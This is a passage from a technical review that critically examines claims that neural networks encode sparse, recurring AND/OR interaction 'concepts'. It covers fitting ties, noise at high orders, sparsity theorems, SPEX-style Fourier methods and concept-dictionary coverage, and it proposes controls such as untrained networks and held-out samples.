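Another kind of tie matters more. Suppose two words each add 1 to the output, whether or not the other is present. Then v is 0 with neither word, 1 with either word alone, and 2 with both. Most people would say these words don't interact, yet each of the following descriptions matches all four values exactly.

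| Description | a | b | a AND b | a OR b | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two interactions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three have the lowest possible sum. Depending on where it starts, the fit may produce no interaction between the words or two strong ones. The same exchange is possible whenever two single words have effects of the same sign, which must be very common in real sentences.

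Some interactions are less uncertain. In the "green hand" example, the description that uses only AND interactions has effects of 0.2 for "green", 0.1 for "hand" and 1.7 for the AND of the two words. Another solution has 0.1 for "green", 0.1 for the OR of the two words and 1.8 for the AND, which also sum to 2.0. Across all the tied solutions, the OR effect ranges from 0 to 0.1 and the AND effect from 1.7 to 1.8, so the idiom has a large effect whichever solution the fit returns.

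Unfinished fitting probably contributed to the BERT result too. Starting with a random γ of variance 1 for every masked version adds large random amounts to the effects, with a typical size of 5.7 for a group of five variables. If the fit stops before removing all of this, the remainder will differ between runs and can easily outrank real effects. The nearly random overlap for BERT-base looks more like a result of unfinished fitting than of ties, because ties should leave strong interactions such as "green hand" in place. However, the published figures can't separate the two causes. Starting from γ = 0, as the 2023 note recommends, makes the result repeatable but doesn't make it the only solution.

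If the fits were unfinished, a better optimiser would fix the problem. If several solutions tie for the lowest sum, the problem is deeper, because the network's outputs and the rule of choosing the lowest sum don't together determine which groups interact. An interaction that is large in one of these solutions and zero in another is a poor candidate for something the network has learned, so the claim about concepts is safer if it covers only interactions that are large in all of them.

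Chen and colleagues responded by fitting several networks together and rewarding interactions they share. A later section covers this method. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, where they compare a network before and after removing some of its parameters. They do so because the sensitivity to γ "hurts the stability of the evaluation". Qin and colleagues still use the ordinary fit to one network at a time.

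### Noise grows with the size of the group

Even the pure AND effects, which have no γs and no ties, can be unreliable for large groups. Suppose each output v(x_T) contains an independent random error with variance σ². The effect of a group of k variables adds or subtracts 2^k of these outputs. The variances of independent errors add in either case, so the variance of the effect is 2^k · σ². The purely random outputs in the first section build up in the same way.

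The error in a pair's interaction has variance 4σ² and standard deviation 2σ, compared with 256σ² and 16σ for a group of eight. With σ = 0.05 on the log-odds scale, an error that would rarely change a prediction, the typical error is 0.1 for a pair and 0.8 for a group of eight. An error of 0.8 is nearly as large as the effect of 0.87 that Lou and colleagues report for "strong" and "spatial". If the largest real effect on a sample were 2, the usual 5% threshold would be 0.1. Among interactions with no real effect, about a third of pairs and nine in ten groups of eight would pass that threshold by chance.

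Rounding is one ordinary source of such errors. Qin and colleagues ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds any number between 16 and 32 to the nearest 1/64. In practice, errors may be less damaging than the formula implies, because they aren't necessarily independent. For instance, an error shared by all the masked versions cancels out of every effect except the empty group's.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning language models, uses the error term because small noise may significantly affect high-order interactions. But the term can also remove real interactions, and it can remove much larger ones among many variables than among few. In a pure AND description, moving every output by at most 2% of the total change can shift a pair's effect by at most 8% of that change. For a group of eight, the limit is 512%.

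Qin and colleagues measured how sensitive the interactions of language models are to prompt format. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details, such as "Answers" versus "ANSWERS" or "A." versus "A)". They treated the words of the question and the options as the variables and the format as fixed background. They called an interaction unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer in both formats.

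The effects of small groups changed less. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" moved only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The researchers' overall score takes the difference between each interaction's two effects, divides it by their mean absolute size, and averages the results. Each ratio can be at most 2, which it reaches when the two effects have opposite signs or one is zero. The most stable model scored 1.27 and the least stable 1.75.

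They interpret this as instability in the models, and some of it surely is, since a change of format can change the answer. But the fitting method would produce some instability by itself, and noise that grows with order would also make large groups look the most sensitive. Fitting the same prompt twice from different starting points would give a baseline to subtract.

### Checks for a careful user

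- Compute the pure AND effects before fitting anything. They are unique, so they show which interactions depend on the introduction of ORs.
- Add together the AND and OR effects of each single variable.
- Solve the fitting problem as a linear programme, the standard problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. With ten variables it has only 2,048 effects and 1,024 outputs, and an ordinary solver can prove that it has found the lowest sum. If gradient descent is the only option, compare the final sums from several random starts. Unequal sums mean that some runs haven't finished, and equal sums with different lists suggest ties.
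- For each interaction of interest, find the smallest and largest effect it can have without raising the total sum. This takes two more linear programmes per interaction. If the range includes zero, the interaction is optional.
- When comparing two lists, include only salient interactions and report the overlap expected by chance for lists of that length.
- Estimate σ by repeating the runs at higher numerical precision or with tiny changes to the input, and compare each order-k effect with 2^(k/2) · σ. An effect of 0.5 may be solid for a pair and meaningless for a group of eight.
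- Vary the tolerance and the threshold. Qin and colleagues tried 16 thresholds, from 5% to 20% on their normalised scale, and the ranking of their models barely changed (an average rank correlation of 0.99). That is reassuring about the ranking, but a stable ranking of models doesn't require the individual interactions to be stable.
- Change something that should make no difference, such as the capitals in a heading, and see which interactions remain.

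## Testing whether a few interactions account for the output

Sparsity is the first of Li and Zhang's four requirements and the only one the researchers have tried to prove. One part of the test counts the salient interactions on a sample, which are those whose effects exceed a chosen threshold. The other part keeps only the largest interactions and measures how well they reproduce the network's outputs on all masked versions of the sample. Both parts are necessary because a thousand effects just below the threshold could together make up much of the output.

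### Where to draw the line

Li and Zhang call an interaction salient if its absolute effect is more than 5% of the largest effect on the same sample. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sets this threshold at 5% for language models and 10% for a small network trained on tabular data. (Jie Ren, who led the causal-graph paper, is a different person.) Zhang and colleagues use the tolerance of their fit, 2% of the average change in output, as a fixed threshold for every sample.

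These rules can give very different counts. Suppose a sample has one effect of 10 and thirty of 0.4, and the average change in output is 10. The threshold is 0.5 under the 5% rule, which gives one salient interaction, and 0.2 under the fixed rule, which gives 31.

Ren and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold hardly matters. The effect of a group S is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^|S| outputs, and they think it very unlikely that these would almost cancel without cancelling completely. They therefore expect most effects below the threshold to be exactly zero. But they also describe the strengths below the threshold in their plots as falling roughly exponentially, which fits this poorly because an exponential decline has no gap. If the whole list of strengths fell exponentially, a sample with 40 salient interactions at a 5% threshold would have about 31 at 10% and 61 at 1%.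 The count would stay modest, but it would depend on the threshold, so it couldn't be read as the number of things the network has learned.

### The counts so far

In 2023 Li and Zhang measured networks trained on tabular data, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and 3D computer models. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample, out of the 256 to 1,024 possible groups of its eight to ten parts. Ren and colleagues soon reported the same pattern in more image classifiers and in LSTMs, an older type of language network. They also enlarged the image parts for handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the interactions stayed about as sparse.

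The August 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues covers much larger models. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, the 3D network PointNet on 100 motorbikes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade and public health. The average number of salient interactions per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. With ten variables there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, so these averages are about 0.5% to 4% of the total.

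For the second part of the test, they kept the 100 largest effects on each sample, added a constant to correct the average, and predicted the output for every masked version of the sample. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the outputs from their mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across models.

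An R² of 0.997 is very high, but it weights all 1,024 masked versions equally, and the intact sample is only one of them. If all the error on a sample came from the intact version, its predicted score would be off by about 1.75 standard deviations. Nothing suggests that this happens, but a separate figure for the intact sample would be useful because its output is the one people want to explain.

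### A hundred effects for a thousand outputs

With ten variables, 100 effects and a constant describe 1,024 outputs, so the description is about a tenth as long as the full table of outputs. For PointNet, whose nine parts give 512 outputs, it is about a fifth as long. This is compression, but much less than a reader might expect from "100 out of 2^n". Some of the sparsity also comes from the fitting procedure, which Zhang and colleagues designed to encourage it.

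Random outputs would fail this test. A hundred terms chosen in advance would explain only about 10% of their variance, and even the best 100 chosen afterwards would explain far less than 99.7%.

A more serious rival explanation is that the outputs are smooth. If each of ten variables added a fixed amount to the score, those ten effects would give an R² of exactly 1 without any interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measured how far single-variable effects fall short of this in a small language model that classifies film reviews. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, single-word effects alone reached an R² of 0.84. Adding all pairs raised it to 0.96, and adding all triples raised it to 0.99. A ten-word review has only 55 single words and pairs, so a short list can explain most of the variation in the output without being selected for sparsity. When a larger model answered questions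 about texts of 8 to 15 sentences, R² was only 0.38 for single sentences, 0.63 with pairs and 0.77 with triples. A high R² from 100 interactions would therefore be much more informative on the second task than on the first.

Two controls would help to separate what training contributes from what the fit and ordinary smoothness contribute.

- **An untrained network.** Give the same architecture random weights and repeat the measurement with the same parts, baseline values, fit and threshold. If the untrained network is as sparse as the trained one, sparsity is no evidence of learning.
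- **Shuffled outputs.** Take a trained network's table and shuffle the outputs among masked versions that keep the same number of variables. This preserves the average score at each level of masking but destroys any connection with particular variables.

Zhang and colleagues report neither. They find that sparsity is similar in small and large models, and infer that it is an intrinsic principle of the logic that networks learn. But all the models they compared were trained, so sparsity could equally well come from something all networks share, trained or not. The other sparsity measurements described here also lack an untrained control.

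There is some reason to expect an untrained network to do well on this test. A 2018 paper by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, which Kang and colleagues cite on sparsity, found that networks tend to compute simple functions even when their weights are random. Until somebody tests an untrained network, sparsity shows only that a network's outputs have a compact description, not that training produced it.

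### The 2023 theorem

In a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, Ren and colleagues tried to prove that sparsity must appear under conditions that most networks meet. They consider only AND interactions and measure each output relative to the output on the fully masked sample, so u(S) = v(x_S) − v(x_∅). Let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all masked versions of the sample that keep exactly m of the n variables. The theorem makes three assumptions.

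1. No group of more than M variables has an effect, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average output never falls as the network sees more of the input, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. Masking doesn't destroy the network's confidence too quickly. For some positive number p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

With p = 1, keeping half the variables must preserve at least half the average score, and with p = 1.5, at least 35% of it.

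The proof works with totals for each order. Let A_k be the sum of the effects of all groups of k variables. A random set of m variables contains a given group of k with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). Averaging the universal matching property over all sets of size m therefore gives

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_k

The second assumption means that none of these averages is negative, and the third, with m′ = 1, means that none exceeds n^p · ū(1). Several weighted sums of the totals A_k must therefore lie in a limited range. Ren and colleagues show that the weights have full rank, so no nonzero set of totals can make all of these sums zero. From this they derive a formula for the size of each total, in which the leading power of n is p + δ, where δ is a correction that depends on how the totals of different orders combine.

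The last step converts totals into counts. Let η_k be A_k divided by the sum of the absolute effects of the same groups. It is 1 or −1 if all those effects have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely. The absolute effects add up to |A_k|/|η_k|, and each salient effect uses up at least the threshold τ. For p between 1 and 2, the number of salient groups of k variables is therefore at most

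R_k ≤ ū(1)/(τ|η_k|) · |λ_k · n^(p+δ) + a_k|

where |λ_k| ≤ 1 and |a_k| < n. If δ and η_k are well behaved, this grows like a modest power of n, while the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

Ren and colleagues checked the assumptions on 1,000 passages from a reading dataset, using ten words from each. They estimated p to be between 0.9 and 1.5. The second assumption held for most passages, and those where it failed had more salient interactions.

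| Model | Samples with rising average output | Salient interactions on those samples | Salient interactions on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 |

Even the highest average is below 8% of the 1,024 groups, so the assumption doesn't seem to be necessary for sparsity. But Ren and colleagues discarded sentences on which masking every chosen word lowered the score by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. A steady rise is least likely on those sentences, so the percentages in the first column are probably too high for ordinary text. The counts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. That is much larger than the mean, so some sentences must have had far more than 29 salient interactions.

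The bound was 184 to 293 for the three language models, while the actual averages were 29 to 51. That is fairly close for a general theorem, but the comparison supports the assumptions less than it seems to. By definition, |A_k|/|η_k| is the sum of the absolute effects, so once η_k has been measured, the bound is the sum of all the absolute effects divided by the threshold. This bound is valid for any function, and calculating it requires computing the interactions first.

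The three assumptions restrict only averages, so they don't rule out large effects that cancel. Suppose each of ten variables adds 1 to the score. Suppose also that half the pairs have an extra effect of +1 and the other half −1, with one of the 45 pairs left out so that the effects cancel, and that groups of every size up to nine follow the same pattern. The averages don't change, and the assumptions still hold with p = 1, but the function now has 1,020 salient interactions instead of ten. Ren and colleagues treat such cancellation as a separate case and accept that their bound is much weaker there.

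### Parity

Some simple functions have no sparse description in terms of ANDs. One example is the function of three variables that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Calculation | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| each single variable | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| each pair | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −2 |
| all three | 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 | 4 |

All seven possible groups have effects: 1, 1, 1, −2, −2, −2 and 4. Allowing ORs helps only a little, reducing the description to five terms. A Fourier description, however, needs a single term besides a constant. Its building blocks are not ANDs but functions that equal +1 when an even number of the variables in a group are present and −1 when an odd number are. If χ is that function for all three variables, the output is 0.5 − 0.5χ. So how sparse a function looks depends on the building blocks. (A later section asks what this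 choice means for concepts.)

With ten variables, all 1,023 nonempty groups have an effect under parity, and the effect doubles in size with each variable added to the group. Ren and colleagues list parity among their exceptions, along with random noise in the output, periodic functions and ORs over many variables. They also trained a small network to judge the parity of ten-digit binary sequences. The network's p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models.

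They regard parity as unlike normal classification, which seems fair. However, a small amount of something similar can spoil the sparsity of a function that looks quite ordinary. In this made-up example, the score depends only on how many of ten variables are present:

| Variables present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.75 | 4 | 4.875 | 5.75 | 7 | 7.75 | 9 | 9.75 |

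The score rises nearly in a straight line. It satisfies all three assumptions, with M = 9 (the value Ren and colleagues use) and p of about 1.4. The effects still grow in size from 0.5 for a pair to 7 for a group of six and 15.75 for a group of eight, with alternating signs from pairs upwards. By the 5% rule, 967 of the 1,024 groups are salient. The bound does not exclude this function because δ can be large, not because effects cancel within an order, since all effects of the same order have the same sign.

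Allowing an approximate match solves this problem. A constant of −0.125 plus 1 for each variable present comes within 0.125 of every score in the table. Ten equal effects and a small constant are therefore enough if each output may move by 2% of 9.75, or 0.195. Ren and colleagues allowed movements of up to 4% when they counted interactions in real networks, but their theorem includes no such tolerance.

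### The 2026 bound

Zhang and colleagues build the tolerance into the theory. They also drop the assumption about high orders and include OR interactions. Two criteria remain, both about the average output v̄(k) when exactly k variables are visible. It must rise with k, and it must do so smoothly:

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. In other words, the average gain from revealing one more variable can't change abruptly. The researchers scale the outputs so that the fully masked sample scores 0 and the intact sample at most 1.

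For any such sequence of averages, they look for totals of AND and OR effects at each order that reproduce every average to within the tolerance ε. M is now the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of these totals (and no longer the highest order, as in the 2023 theorem). The number of effects larger than ε is then at most

U = M/(ηε)

The reasoning is the same as before. η is the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of all the individual absolute effects. Dividing the first sum by η therefore gives the second, which undoes the effect of cancellation, and dividing by ε turns the result into a count. On these definitions, the step also needs the totals in the actual fit to be no larger than M. They could be larger, because M is the minimum and the fit minimises a different sum.

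The theory does not predict η. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't derived its distribution, and they measure it instead. For language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 on more than 96.6% of samples. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on more than 86.9%. These values are reassuringly far from zero, but obtaining them requires the fitted interactions, so we can't use the theory to predict whether a new network will be sparse.

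Zhang and colleagues' numerical results for the bound also concern M, not U. For each choice of n, C and ε, they generated 10,000 random sequences that meet the two criteria and reported the value of M that 95% of the sequences stay below. They then compared M with the number of possible interactions, but M is a sum of effects and becomes a count only after division by η and ε. If the average score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, M is about 1. With ε at 0.02 and η at 0.247, U is then about 200, and each further unit of M adds another 200. Ten variables have only 2,048 possible effects, so the bound excludes nothing once M passes about 10. The counts of 10 to 79 in real models are much lower than the theory requires, and the direct measurements remain the better evidence.

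### Inputs with hundreds of parts

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tested sparsity on much longer inputs with methods that don't need every masked version of the input. Kang and colleagues designed their method, SPEX, for inputs of about 1,000 words. It looks for large Fourier terms, which don't amplify noise as AND effects do. An earlier algorithm that searched for AND effects directly failed in practice because of this amplification.

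SPEX borrows its main idea from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message even if some of its digits arrive wrong.

1. Choose a structured set of 256 masked versions and run the model on them. A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of a large batch of Fourier terms. If only a few terms are large, most batches contain at most one of them.
2. Repeat with shifted masks, in which a chosen set of variables switches between kept and masked. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched variables.
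3. Read off the pattern of sign changes. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so the pattern identifies the group even if noise has reversed some signs.
4. Subtract the terms found so far from all the batches, which may expose others, and continue until no more appear.

The procedure uses three such sets of masks. It takes about 28,000 runs for an input of 50 words and 43,000 for one of 1,500, whereas a complete table for 50 words would take 2^50 runs. Kang and colleagues tested the results on 10,000 random masks per sample. For long inputs, almost none of these masks had been used to find the interactions, so this test is stricter than reproducing the outputs used to find them. The results on film reviews were as follows.

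| Words in review | Fourier terms found | R² | R² from single words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

In the bottom row, about 80 terms, out of more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, predict 71% of the variance, which is striking evidence of structure. But we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining 29% consists of a few large terms that the method missed or a great many small ones. The falling number of terms also doesn't show that models process long texts more simply, because SPEX had only two to three times as many runs for long texts, where the search is vastly harder. Random masks also keep about half the words, nearly always between 450 and 550 in a review of 1,000, so the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves on the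 intact review.

The top row most closely matches the experiments of Zhang's group, but it looks much less sparse. SPEX found an average of 37% of all possible Fourier terms on these short reviews, though many may be tiny, since SPEX doesn't apply a 5% threshold. A claim that a network is sparse means little unless it specifies the building blocks, the threshold and the accuracy.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a pattern in the SPEX results. When a group has a large Fourier term, the groups formed by leaving out one of its members usually have large terms too. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also on the list of largest terms. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier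 ones. These trees find nested groups well, and their Fourier terms can be calculated exactly. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set from the trees.

This nesting indirectly supports describing networks with ANDs. The Fourier expansion of an AND of three variables has terms of equal size for all eight subsets of those variables, so a model built from ANDs would show this nesting, unlike one built from parities. But ORs also produce it, and a sum of word effects passed through a nonlinear function can too, so the nesting is not unique to ANDs. Butler and colleagues also found that their trees did badly on artificial functions made of ten separate five-variable parities, which are sparse but not nested. If real models contained such interactions, ProxySPEX would tend to miss them.

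A short Fourier list also doesn't guarantee accurate AND effects. Kang and colleagues give the conversion as

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

where F(T) is the Fourier term for group T. For a group of five, the conversion multiplies any omitted terms by 32. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), which introduces a successor called ProxySHAP, notes that ProxySPEX keeps just enough terms to cover 95% of the total squared size. That cut-off makes the later refinement step affordable. The discarded 5% may hardly affect predictions on random masks, yet it can still change which large groups appear to have strong AND effects.

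## Testing whether the same interactions recur across samples

Sparsity is measured on one sample at a time, so a network could pass the sparsity test even if every sample had an unrelated set of interactions. Li and Zhang therefore consider recurrence across samples more important than sparsity. Their test, which Zhang and colleagues repeated in 2026, measures how well one short list covers the salient interactions found across all the samples in a class.

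### The concept dictionary

1. Choose a class, such as motorbikes, and compute the interactions of each of its samples.
2. Keep the salient interactions of each sample x, and call this set Ω_x.
3. For each interaction, count the samples on which it is salient.
4. Put the k interactions with the highest counts into a concept dictionary, D_k.
5. Find the share of each sample's salient interactions that the dictionary contains, and average these shares over the samples.

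The result is

ρ(k) = average over x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

Suppose three scans of motorbikes have these salient interactions:

| Scan | Salient interactions |
|---|---|
| 1 | seat; light and front wheel; handle and gas tank; seat and back wheel |
| 2 | seat; light and front wheel; back frame |
| 3 | seat; handle and gas tank |

The seat is salient on all three scans, so it enters the dictionary first. It covers 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 of the three lists, for an average ρ(1) of 36%. Adding the two pairs that occur twice raises the coverage to 3/4, 2/3 and 1, for an average ρ(3) of 81%. A dictionary of all five interactions covers all three lists in full.

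A high ρ(k) says little about how often a typical entry recurs, because entries that aren't salient on a sample cost nothing. It also ignores the sign of an effect. If a pair of parts strongly raises the score on one scan and strongly lowers it on another, it counts as recurring. (Consistency of sign has its own test, which a later section covers.)

### Coverage in 2023 and 2026

Li and Zhang built dictionaries for faces with eyeglasses, motorbikes, birds, handwritten threes and two sets of tabular data. They called an interaction salient if its effect exceeded 10% of the largest effect on that sample, and found that 30 to 100 entries usually covered 60% to 80% of the salient interactions. At their usual 5% threshold, similar coverage required 40 to 150 entries. A larger dictionary is expected here because a lower threshold makes every sample's list of salient interactions longer.

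In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported two more cases, both with nine hand-labelled parts. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, 100 entries covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on 50 faces with eyeglasses. For PointNet, 100 entries covered 68.7% of those on 100 motorbikes.

They describe this as strong transferability, but coverage can be high even when most entries are absent from most samples. If every motorbike had 40 salient interactions, the dictionary would contain about 27 of them, so an average entry would be salient on 27% of the scans. With 79 salient interactions per scan, the highest average they report for any model, that figure would be 54%. A few entries near the top may still be salient on nearly every motorbike.

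### Comparisons with chance

Nine parts form 511 groups. Each group can be an AND or an OR, but the two are the same for a single part, so there are 2 × 511 − 9 = 1,013 distinct interactions. A hundred of these picked at random would cover about a tenth of any sample's list.

That comparison is too easy, because the dictionary contains the interactions that were most frequent in the same samples the researchers score it on, rather than interactions picked at random. Neither Li and Zhang nor Zhang and colleagues mention setting any samples aside. Even if every sample's salient interactions were random, some would come up more often by luck, and the dictionary would contain those. With 40 random salient interactions per sample, the expected coverage is as follows.

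| Dictionary of 100 entries | 50 faces | 100 motorbikes |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 10% | 10% |
| Most frequent entries, if salience were random | 23% | 19% |
| Measured | 83.0% | 68.7% |

The measured values are far above both kinds of chance, so salience is certainly not random. The chance level was higher for the 2023 results if the dictionary's entries were groups of parts, as its definition suggests. In that case, 100 random entries out of 511 would cover a fifth of a sample's list. For birds, which have eight labelled parts and therefore 255 groups, 100 random entries would cover two fifths.

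Scoring the dictionary on samples that weren't used to build it would remove the advantage of luck. A researcher can leave out one sample, build the dictionary from the others, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for every sample. This would take almost no extra computation, because the interactions have already been calculated and the network doesn't have to run again.

A more serious problem is that small groups of parts may be salient more often than large ones. Only 81 of the 1,013 interactions involve at most two parts: nine single parts, 36 AND pairs and 36 OR pairs. A dictionary of 100 interactions can hold them all. Suppose that 27 of a motorbike's 40 salient interactions are among these 81. Then a list of all the small interactions, made without looking at any motorbike, would cover 68% of that sample's salient interactions, almost exactly PointNet's score.

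Weighted sums easily pass the sparsity test, and they would pass this one too. If the output were a sum of nine contributions, one from each part, a dictionary of the nine single parts would cover every sample completely.

Neither Li and Zhang nor Zhang and colleagues report how well a dictionary of small groups would do, and the 2026 results don't include the sizes of the salient interactions on the faces and motorbikes. Some evidence suggests that small groups aren't the whole explanation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, counted salient AND interactions in several small networks and found more of middle order than of low order. In networks like those, a list of single parts and pairs would miss many of the salient interactions. But they didn't allow ORs, and the 2026 dictionaries mix ANDs with ORs, so the sizes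 could well differ there.

The cleanest control would replace each salient interaction in each sample with a random one of the same size and type, then build and score a dictionary in the usual way. If the real dictionary covers much more than the randomized one, then particular groups of variables recur, not just small groups in general. I expect some gap, since a face classifier that detects eyeglasses presumably relies more on the eyes than the chin, but we can't tell how large it is from the published scores.

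The fitting procedure can also affect how often interactions recur across samples. In the BERT experiment described earlier, two fits to the same sentence produced lists of interactions that barely overlapped, and such instability would lower recurrence. Starting every fit from the same values could raise it, because the procedure would tend to break ties the same way each time.

### Training samples and test samples

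The closest thing to a test on new samples compares average effects instead of dictionaries. Zhou and colleagues averaged the effect of each group of a given order over the training samples of a class, then over the test samples. They compared the two lists of averages by separating positive from negative effects, adding up the smaller value in each pair, and dividing by the sum of the larger values.

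For example, suppose one group has an average effect of 0.6 in training and 0.5 in testing, and another has −0.2 in training and 0.1 in testing. The first group adds 0.5 to the sum of smaller values and 0.6 to the sum of larger ones. The second group's effects have opposite signs, so it adds nothing to the first sum and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the second. The similarity is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, compared with 1 for identical lists.

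In networks trained on census records, television news and handwritten digits, low-order interactions were usually more similar between training and test samples than high-order ones. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for AND and OR interactions, using digits and the first ten classes of each of three photograph collections. Similarity again fell as the order rose.

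These results make it likely that at least small interactions would recur in a proper test on new samples, but they don't establish it, because two averages can agree when the individual samples don't. A group that is salient on a third of the training samples, and on an equally large but different set of cases in testing, would look stable. Noise also affects large groups more, as the section on computing interactions explained, so it may account for part of the decline.

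There is another reason why large groups recur less, and it applies even if they are real. Zhou and colleagues consider an interaction whose effect is a product of one factor per variable. Let α be the distance between a variable's value and its baseline, and let the value vary randomly around its usual level with standard deviation δ. In the simplest case each factor is 1 + e/α, where e is the random variation. The average effect is then 1 whatever the number of variables k, but its variance is

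(1 + δ²/α²)^k − 1

With δ at 0.3α, the variance is 0.09 for one variable, 0.19 for two and 0.99 for eight. The eight-variable effect varies by about as much as its average, so it will be salient on some samples and negligible on others, even though the function applies the same rule to all of them. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs of trained networks, the variance of the effects grew roughly exponentially with order.

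Testing for recurrence therefore favors small groups of input variables, which may recur across samples for reasons unrelated to concepts. The test may also miss large groups that the network does use.

### The same part in every sample

Counting how often an interaction recurs requires each input variable to represent the same thing in every sample. If the third variable is the nose in one photograph, it must be the nose in all of them. Hand-labelled parts guarantee this, but a grid does not. When a face moves a little to the left, the square that contained the nose contains a cheek, and the interaction between nose and mouth is recorded as one between different variables.

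Zhang, Lin and colleagues used grids, sampling ten squares from the central region of each image. For handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size, a position has a fairly stable meaning. In a photograph of a dog, the same square may show an ear, a paw or the grass. Similar average effects then reflect how the network treats a region of the picture, and are hard to interpret as a recurring concept.

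The need to align samples has also narrowed the range of classes tested. Motorbikes all have two wheels, a seat and a frame in much the same arrangement, and faces are even more regular, so recurrence should be easiest to find in these classes. Recurrence would be more impressive for chairs, or for animals in any pose, but someone would first have to decide which parts correspond across samples.

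Interactions may recur across aligned samples simply because the samples are similar. Any function that changes gradually with its input will produce similar tables of outputs for similar motorbikes, and similar tables have similar interactions. An untrained network, suggested earlier as a control for sparsity, could therefore show considerable recurrence. Corrupting the training data lowers coverage, as a later section describes, so training has some influence, but nobody has measured how much recurrence an untrained network shows.

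A further control would be to build the dictionary from faces with eyeglasses and score it on faces without them, using the same network output for both. This is possible because both groups have the same nine parts. If coverage stayed at 83%, the dictionary would describe how the network responds to faces in general, whereas a large drop would mean its entries are tied to eyeglasses. Neither paper on concept dictionaries reports this comparison.

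### Tic-tac-toe

The rules of tic-tac-toe determine which patterns should recur, whereas nobody knows this in advance for photographs. Li and Zhang trained two networks to recognise final boards on which the player with the crosses has won, and both classified every board correctly. The nine squares are the input variables, with a value of 1 for a cross, −1 for a nought and 0 for a blank. The true patterns are the eight possible lines of three.

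The fourth square is in the same place on every board, so aligning the samples takes no labelling. Li and Zhang still restricted their dictionary to winning boards with crosses in squares 4, 5 and 6, the middle row, on the grounds that winning boards fall into eight sub-categories.

The choice of samples can greatly change the coverage. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a tic-tac-toe board has a complete line of crosses and 0 otherwise, and masking a square removes its cross. On a board with one complete line, the only nonzero effect belongs to the AND of the three squares in that line. If that line is the middle row in every sample, a dictionary with one entry covers 100% of the salient interactions. If the samples are divided equally among the eight possible lines, one entry covers 12.5%, and covering 100% takes eight entries.

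Both scores are correct. The network is the same in both cases and contains exactly the right concepts. Only the variety of patterns within the class differs, so a low score with a small k doesn't necessarily mean that the network has failed to learn anything general.

The restriction also fixes what the squares contain. Square 4 always holds a cross in the chosen boards, but across all winning boards it may hold a cross, a nought or nothing, and these should affect the output quite differently. The tests on other data have no comparable restriction. Motorbikes presumably have sub-categories too, such as scooters and racing bikes, and PointNet's 68.7% might rise if someone separated them. Separating them would be reasonable, but it requires knowing how to divide the category. The researchers knew how to divide the tic-tac-toe boards because they knew the rule that the network had to learn.

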